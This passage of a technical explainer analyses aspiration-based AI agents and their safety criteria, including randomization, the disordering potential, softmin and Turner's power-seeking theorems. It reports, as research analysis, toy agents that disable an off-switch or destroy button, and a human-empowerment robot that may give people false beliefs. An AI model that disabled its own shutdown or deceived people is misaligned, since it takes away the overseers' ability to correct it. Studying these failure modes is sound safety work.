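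5. Draw a candidate with these probabilities and keep its action-aspiration.

Lemma 2 shows that step 4 always has a solution, whatever candidates the agent picks. Since x lies in the simplex, the arrows from x to the corners can be weighted so that they sum to zero. The shifts in step 3 have the same directions as these arrows and differ only in length, so they also sum to zero under adjusted weights. The mixture of the shifted copies then lies inside $\mathcal E$. This solution gives $a_0$ a probability of zero, and the linear program makes that probability as large as possible.

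If every aspiration is a single point, the program has d+1 equations for d+2 probabilities, so some optimal solution uses at most d+1 actions. In the example with the three shops, the target was three apples for three euros. Suppose the reference policies are A, B and C, each also the candidate for its own corner, and the free choice is D. Every lottery that meets the target gives D a probability between 0 and 3/5. The optimal solution gives D a probability of 3/5, A and C 1/5 each, and B zero.

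The agent can freely choose $a_0$ but not its probability. If it had chosen A in this example, the program could have assigned A a probability of at most 1/3, because any lottery that gives A a higher probability misses the target.

### Passing the aspiration to the next state

As in Algorithm 1, the aspirations in all possible next states must average correctly. To achieve this for a single point e in the action's reference simplex, the agent first writes e as a mixture of the corners, $e=\sum_i w_iQ^{\pi_i}(s,a)$, where $Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ is the expected Total of taking action a and then following reference policy i. It then applies the same weights to the corners $V^{\pi_i}(s')$ in the next state. Dima and colleagues call this a tracing map. With one metric, the weights are 1−λ and λ, and the map is the rescaling step of Algorithm 1. The same proof shows that the average is correct, with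 the weights in place of λ.

Applying the map to every point of a larger set generally fails when d exceeds 1. Suppose the action-aspiration is a horizontal segment and there are two equally likely next states. The map may tilt the segment upwards for one state and downwards for the other. If the agent then aims for the left end in one state and the right end in the other, the average of those two points lies off the original segment.

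Dima and colleagues therefore map only the centre of the set, place an unchanged copy around the mapped centre, and shrink the copy if it sticks out of the next state's simplex. The agent has to do this only for the state it reaches.

This affects goals of the form "at least E". In the market example, taking the bus yields at most four apples on average, so an agent that takes it and wants at least three has the interval [3, 4]. At the market, rescaling both ends gives [4.5, 6], which still includes the maximum of six, but the shifted copy, [4.75, 5.75], does not. Shifting can therefore leave an agent that started as a satisficer with an upper limit below the maximum.

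The aspiration can shrink but never grow, and the designer partly controls how fast it shrinks. Smaller action-aspirations are easier to combine, so the program can give the free action a higher probability, but they leave fewer acceptable results for later steps. One schedule multiplies the size by at most $(1-1/T)^{1/d}$ when T steps remain, so the volume falls evenly to zero over the episode.

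The agent could instead clip the shifted copy, keeping only the part inside the simplex. This preserves more of the set, but each step can add d+1 new faces, and the number of corners may become very large.

### The cost, and what one simplex leaves out

| Task | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the reference policies, once per task | about 2d+1 backward passes through the MDP | conjecture and experiments |
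| Choosing an action, every step | order of $d^4\,\lvert A\rvert\,L$ | proof |
| Passing the aspiration on, every step | order of $d^3L$ | proof |

Here |A| is the number of actions and L measures the numerical precision. The amount of computation per step does not depend on the number of states. Doubling the number of metrics multiplies the bound for choosing an action by 16.

Both proved bounds in the table assume that the aspiration is a simplex. The general bounds grow with the number of corners, and a box in d dimensions has $2^d$ corners. A goal that sets a range for the probability of each of ten events is a box with 1,024 corners, whereas a simplex in ten dimensions has eleven. For natural goals like this one, the proved bound grows exponentially with the number of metrics.

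Another limitation of the theorem is that the simplex depends on the target. The interval between the minimizer and the maximizer covers every feasible result when there is one metric, but a single simplex usually does not when there are more. A triangle covers at most half of a square, and a tetrahedron at most a third of a cube. In the shop example, the triangle ABC happens to contain every feasible result, but ACD contains only 5/9 of the area.

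The agent still meets its aspiration if the aspiration overlaps the reference simplex. However, it ignores every feasible result outside the simplex, at the start and in later states. A user who changes the target may also have to wait for a new search, whereas with one metric the same two policies work for all targets.

### How much randomness is necessary

Researchers have studied a similar problem for decades in constrained MDPs, where the agent maximizes one expected quantity while keeping others within limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with K limits on long-run average costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this to discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. With M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more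 actions in total across all states than a policy without randomness.

The same count works for an exact target. A linear program can find how often a policy should take each action in each state. It has one equation per state and d more for the target, one for each metric, so a basic solution uses one action in each visited state plus at most d extra actions in total. In an MDP with ten non-terminal states and two metrics, twelve state-action pairs are enough. Dima and colleagues' agent may mix three or four actions in every state, which is far more randomness than the target requires.

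A single lottery over d+1 pure policies at the start of the episode is also enough, even when the results are not sums of Deltas. In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) use Carathéodory's theorem to prove this for any measures of success whose expected values are finite under every strategy. In their example, a commuter chooses between a bicycle and a train that a strike often delays. No pure strategy achieves both a probability above 90% of arriving at work on time and an average travel time below 27 minutes. A lottery between always waiting for the train and switching to the bicycle after two attempts achieves both.

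*Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) proves the bound of d+1 policies for a class of MDPs that may have infinitely many states. This part of the argument therefore does not require finite environments like those of Dima and colleagues.

The relevant d is the number of independent quantities. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) studies a network of K sensors, with a limit on how often each sensor transmits and another on the network as a whole. Mixing K+1 policies is enough, rather than the K+2 that these K+1 limits would suggest, because the total number of transmissions is the sum over the sensors. Similarly, an agent that tracks apples, oranges and total fruit has only two independent metrics.

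Carathéodory's theorem can also limit how many actions are mixed in a single state when the model is uncertain, even if the agent has only one reward. In a robust MDP, the agent prepares for the worst case among a set of possible transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the theorem to show that an optimal policy needs at most one more action per state than the dimension of that set.

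### Learning to reach a convex set

All of these calculations require a model of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) presents ApproPO, which learns to bring the expected results into a convex set without such a model. In each round, the method adjusts a list of weights according to how the latest policy's results miss the set. An ordinary learning algorithm then looks for a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the metrics. After T rounds, the agent draws one of the T policies at random and follows it for the whole episode.

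If the target set is reachable, the distance between the expected result and the set shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, apart from errors made by the learning algorithm. Halving the distance may therefore take four times as many rounds. Dima and colleagues contrast this with their own search, which would need only about 2d+1 policies and then meet the aspiration exactly. But this compares a proved worst case with a conjectured average, and their agent would not meet the aspiration exactly if it had to learn the values of its reference policies.

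ApproPO also has an advantage when there are many metrics. Miryoosefi and colleagues tested it on a small grid where a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. One version also required the rover to spread its visits over the grid, which raised the number of metrics from 2 to 66. The method met the safety limit in both versions after about 8,000 steps of experience. With 66 metrics, the factor $d^4$ in the bound of Dima and colleagues is about 19 million at every step of an episode, whereas an agent trained with ApproPO only has to follow the policy it drew at the start.

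## Which actions to mix, and whether mixing makes an agent safer

Many lotteries can have the same average, but their single results may lie closer to the target or further from it. Take a lottery that hits the target x on average, and replace one of its results, y, with a mixture Y of extreme points that averages y. The expected squared distance from the target then changes from $\lVert y-x\rVert^2$ to

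$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Y-x\rVert^2=\lVert y-x\rVert^2+\mathbb E\,\lVert Y-y\rVert^2$$

The last term is never negative, and is zero only if y is already a corner. Replacing inner points with corners therefore never reduces the spread and usually increases it.

In the example with the three shops, the expected squared distance from the target is 12 for the lottery over A, B and C, and 6 for the one over A, C and D. These numbers depend on the units because they add squared apples to squared euros, but the lottery that uses the inner point D has the smaller spread in any units.

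### How extremes return

An agent that avoids extreme actions now may still have to take them later. With a single metric, this happens whenever it takes an action whose feasibility interval does not contain its state-aspiration. For example, the robot that walked to get 2.5 apples then had to buy as few as it could.

From then on, the criteria for choosing candidates matter only when several actions tie for the maximum or minimum. The agent has to apply them earlier, while several actions can still meet the aspiration.

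### Fourteen apples in a week

The SatisfIA group first tried criteria that use only numbers the agent already has at each step. One of them, the squared deviation of aspiration, measures how far an action would move the aspiration:

$$\mathrm{SDA}(s,a)=\frac{(E(s,a)-E(s))^2}{(\overline V(s)-\underline V(s))^2}$$

An agent could choose actions by minimizing a quantity that is zero for every action whose feasibility interval contains the state-aspiration. It would then take such an action with certainty whenever one existed, which would keep the variance of the Total low. The group objects that near the end of an episode there may be only one such action or none, so safety criteria could not affect the choice. Many members of the project also believe that some randomness makes an agent safer.

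Two other criteria are meant to keep the agent moderate. The squared extremity of aspiration (SEA) is the squared distance between an action's aspiration and the midpoint of its feasibility interval. The squared extremity of Delta (SED) applies the same idea to the change in the current step. The group scales both to lie between 0 and 1.

The test case is an agent that has a week to bring home 14 apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six. On the first day its feasibility interval is [−42, 42], and an action that changes the total by *a* apples has the interval [*a* − 36, *a* + 36]. The target of 14 lies in all these intervals, so every action has an SDA of zero.

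The midpoint of each action's interval is a. An agent that minimizes SEA picks the a closest to 14, so it harvests six apples. The next day it needs eight more and again harvests six. On the third day it harvests the last two and then rests.

An agent that minimizes SED starts by doing nothing, because a change of zero is the least extreme. It can wait for four days. On the fifth day, waiting again would leave at most twelve apples within reach, so its under-achieving candidate is 0, with an action-aspiration of 12. The over-achieving candidate is 2. Its action-aspiration of 14 equals the state-aspiration, so the agent harvests two apples with probability 1. It then needs six on each of the last two days.

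| What the agent minimizes | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of the two, on a common scale | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

When the agent uses the sum of the two criteria, it harvests each day about half of what it still needs. After the fourth day it needs one more apple, which it picks at random on one of the remaining days, at the latest on the last day.

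All three agents harvest six apples on at least one day, although two apples a day would also give fourteen. The criteria fail because they use only one step of lookahead. SEA doesn't measure how extreme the current harvest is, and SED doesn't measure the harvests that waiting makes necessary. An agent that minimized the sum of the squared Deltas over the whole week would harvest two apples every day.

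### Disordering potential

A criterion that looks ahead must be computed recursively, like the expected Total in the Bellman equations. Dima and colleagues propose the disordering potential, the largest Shannon entropy (a measure of unpredictability) that any policy could give to the future course of the environment. The agent should avoid states from which it could cause great disorder, whether through an internal failure or on purpose.

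The potential H is zero in final states. For all other states,

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},\qquad H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[-\log P(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\bigr]$$

The second equation adds the unpredictability of the next state to the expected potential afterwards. To derive the first equation, suppose a policy picks action a with probability $p_a$. The entropy from state s onwards is then $\sum_a p_a\,(H(s,a)-\log p_a)$. This is largest when $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{H(s,a)}$, and the maximum is the logarithm in the first equation.

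In the market example, the robot can buy one or two packs at the market, so the potential there is log 2. At home, the potential is 0 for staying, log 2 for walking, and log 3 for taking the bus. The bus has the highest potential because it is unreliable and may also lead to the choice at the market. But if the target is 2.5 apples, the bus is also the only action with an SDA of zero, so a criterion for hitting the target closely and a criterion for safety can favour different actions.

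The disordering potential does not depend on the aspiration, so the agent can compute it once per task. Other criteria depend on how the agent will act later. One measures how far the agent deviates from a default policy, which could be learned by watching people do similar tasks. To compute it, the agent needs the probabilities of all its possible actions in later states, but the basic algorithm only draws one action at a time.

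However, an agent can lower the disordering potential without becoming safer. If the model includes people, their choices contribute to the entropy, so the agent can lower the potential by leaving them with less to decide.

### Softmin instead of a minimum

An agent that strictly minimized a safety criterion would again be optimizing a score that its designers may have specified wrongly. Dima and colleagues therefore draw candidates with a softmin rule, which makes an action less likely the worse it scores:

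$$\pi(a)\propto\exp\Bigl(-\beta\sum_j\alpha_j\,g_j(a)\Bigr)$$

Here the $g_j$ are the criteria, the $\alpha_j$ are their weights, and β sets how strongly the criteria affect the choice. At β = 0 all eligible actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the rule approaches strict minimization. Designers can choose β so that the best action is always, say, ten times as likely as the worst.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes an action it has rated as bad. Suppose half of the eligible actions have the worst score and half have the best, with odds of ten to one in favor of the best. If this holds for all candidates, the agent takes a bad action with probability 1/11 in each step. Over ten steps, the probability of at least one bad action is about 61%. This may be acceptable if bad actions only waste time, but not if a single one does permanent damage.

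A weighted sum also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. The SatisfIA group suggests filtering instead. The agent keeps only the actions within the best tenth of the range on one criterion, filters those by a second, and uses softmin only for the last criterion. This rules out the worst actions, provided that they score badly on the criteria.

### Does randomness itself protect?

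Dima and colleagues argue that choosing at random among adequate actions can itself be a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They compare this approach to quantilization, in which an agent ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected return and draws one at random from the top n%.

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of its base distribution makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is in that distribution. If harmful actions have a total probability of one in a million in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes one with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

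Mixing actions to hit a target does not limit the probability of a harmful action. The agent computes its probabilities from the positions of the candidates and the target, and a harmful candidate can receive a probability close to 1. Randomness protects only when the agent draws the candidates. With odds of at most ten to one, softmin makes no action more than ten times as likely as it would be in a uniform draw from the eligible actions. This bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare among the eligible ones.

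In a discussion of the first posts, Heitzig wrote that unsafe ways of reaching a goal might not be rare enough for a uniformly random choice of policy to avoid them. He also expects that choosing whole policies at random would take too much computation in complex environments. He therefore prefers explicit safety criteria to plain randomization.

Choosing actions at random also differs from choosing a plan at random. Alex Turner, a researcher known for theorems about power-seeking in AI, illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. A player who presses buttons at random soon dies, but one who picks a possible final state at random and steers towards it will usually have to survive the first level, because most final states come later. An aspiration-based agent falls between the two, since it may draw its candidates at random but corrects its course at every step to get the average right.

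### Turner's argument about power-seeking

Turner argues that weaker optimization does not remove the incentive to gain power. Suppose an agent can get a cherry without gaining power, or an apple or a banana by gaining it. The second set of outcomes contains two copies of the first, because swapping the cherry with either the apple or the banana turns the first set into part of the second.

There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three fruits. A maximizer picks the apple or the banana in four cases and the cherry in two. A satisficer that picks at random among fruits worth at least 3 always has two to choose from. In two cases these are the apple and the banana, and in the other four the cherry is one of them and has a probability of 1/2. The satisficer is therefore more likely to pick from the larger set (the apple and the banana) than to pick the cherry in two cases,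 and equally likely in the other four.

The general argument uses two properties of a decision rule:

- If two outcomes swap places and their utilities swap with them, the probabilities of choosing them swap too.
- The agent is at least as likely to choose something from a set as from any part of that set.

Whenever such a rule favours the cherry, swapping the cherry's utility with the apple's makes the rule favour the apple, and likewise for the banana. In general, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

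When a reader raised this argument against the aspiration-based design, Heitzig replied that he saw no formal proof of the general claim. He also suspected that the counting implicitly assumed an agent that picks uniformly at random from some set of policies, which his algorithms don't do.

Turner's theorem, however, has been proved for any agent that treats plans with equal expected utilities alike. This includes agents that choose uniformly, agents that favour options with higher expected utility, and agents that pick the plan whose expected utility is closest to a target. The theorem also applies to the single lottery between the maximizing and the minimizing policy if it breaks ties evenly, because the lottery's probability depends only on the target and the two extreme values.

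Heitzig's conclusion still holds for agents with explicit safety criteria, but for a different reason. Such an agent treats plans differently if they have the same expected Total but different disordering potentials. Turner lists a built-in bias towards outcomes that need no power as one way around his theorems, and gives imitation learning as an example.

But the bias has to be strong enough to offset the number of plans that involve gaining power. Suppose an agent draws from one safe plan and 1,000 plans that involve gaining power, and softmin makes each of the 1,000 ten times less likely than the safe one. The agent still gains power with a probability of about 99%. In one of Turner's toy examples, the number of copies is about $10^{182}$. The agents of Dima and colleagues draw single actions instead of whole plans, so the imbalance may be much smaller, but a softmin rule with fixed odds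 cannot guarantee that the agent avoids gaining power. Filtering can guarantee it if the criterion excludes every plan that involves gaining power.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) doubts that we can learn much about real agents from the counting. He examines the original 2021 theorem, which covers only optimal agents. An agent acts on the values it has, so if it values shutdown most, it shuts down, whatever it would do under most rearrangements of its values. Turner acknowledges that designers who know a lot about their objective can avoid the theorems' conclusions, but he thinks relying on this is risky because designers often fail to foresee what an objective leads to.

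Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is the better choice under most rearrangements. Either adding Dreamland would be an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states hardly differ, in which case the number of states does not predict behaviour well. The second possibility is also a problem for the disordering potential. With 100 connected states and ten steps, Dreamland has $100^{10}$ possible courses, so its potential is very high even though nothing harmful can happen there.

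### Conflicting goals

Another objection, from a reader of the first posts, is that the real danger is conflict between goals, not maximization. An agent that wants a few trillion paperclips, rather than as many as possible, may still find that people would stop it and that the surest way to succeed is to remove them.

An aspiration-based agent only has to get the average right, so it does not need the surest way to reach its target. Whether that makes it safer depends on the target. Suppose an agent can make up to 1.5 trillion paperclips. If it leaves its off-switch alone, people switch it off with probability 1/2 before it has made any. The feasibility interval, in trillions of expected paperclips, is then [0, 0.75] for leaving the switch alone and [0, 1.5] for disabling it.

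If the target is 0.5 trillion, both intervals contain it, and a safety criterion can favour leaving the switch alone, in which case the agent aims for one trillion if it stays on. If the target is one trillion, only the second interval contains it. Clipping then gives action-aspirations of 0.75 and 1 trillion, so Algorithm 1 disables the switch with probability 1. A limited goal that is close enough to the maximum can therefore create the same conflict as an unlimited one.

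Heitzig agrees that conflicting goals are a severe problem and describes aspirations as a potentially necessary ingredient of safety, not a complete plan. He thinks the system should reject a task like making a trillion paperclips because it would probably interfere with other people's foreseeable goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He expects the jury would turn down almost all maximization goals and accept mostly aspirations, which is why he wants to know how an agent can fulfil them safely.

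### From aspirations to human power

In the same discussion, Heitzig named measures of the agent's own power as an important class of safety criteria. By 2025 he was also working on measures of human power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could achieve, and how reliably:

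$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g V(s,g)^2$$

Here $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person achieves goal g if they try. A choice between two certain outcomes gives one bit of power, and a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes gives zero bits. The agent combines this measure across people and over time, gives extra weight to people with little power, and needs no information about which goals people actually have.

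This agent maximizes softly instead of trying to hit a target on average, so better actions are more likely but none is certain. The reason is similar to the one for softmin. The measure may miss some important aspect of power, and full maximization could then do great damage. In a small grid world, a robot trained this way learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

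The approach also has unwelcome effects. The robot may give people false beliefs about one another if this helps them achieve more. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised measure from axioms and calls for independent experts to look for flaws in the approach. Heitzig and Potham also analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. In most cases the robot keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because using it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help.
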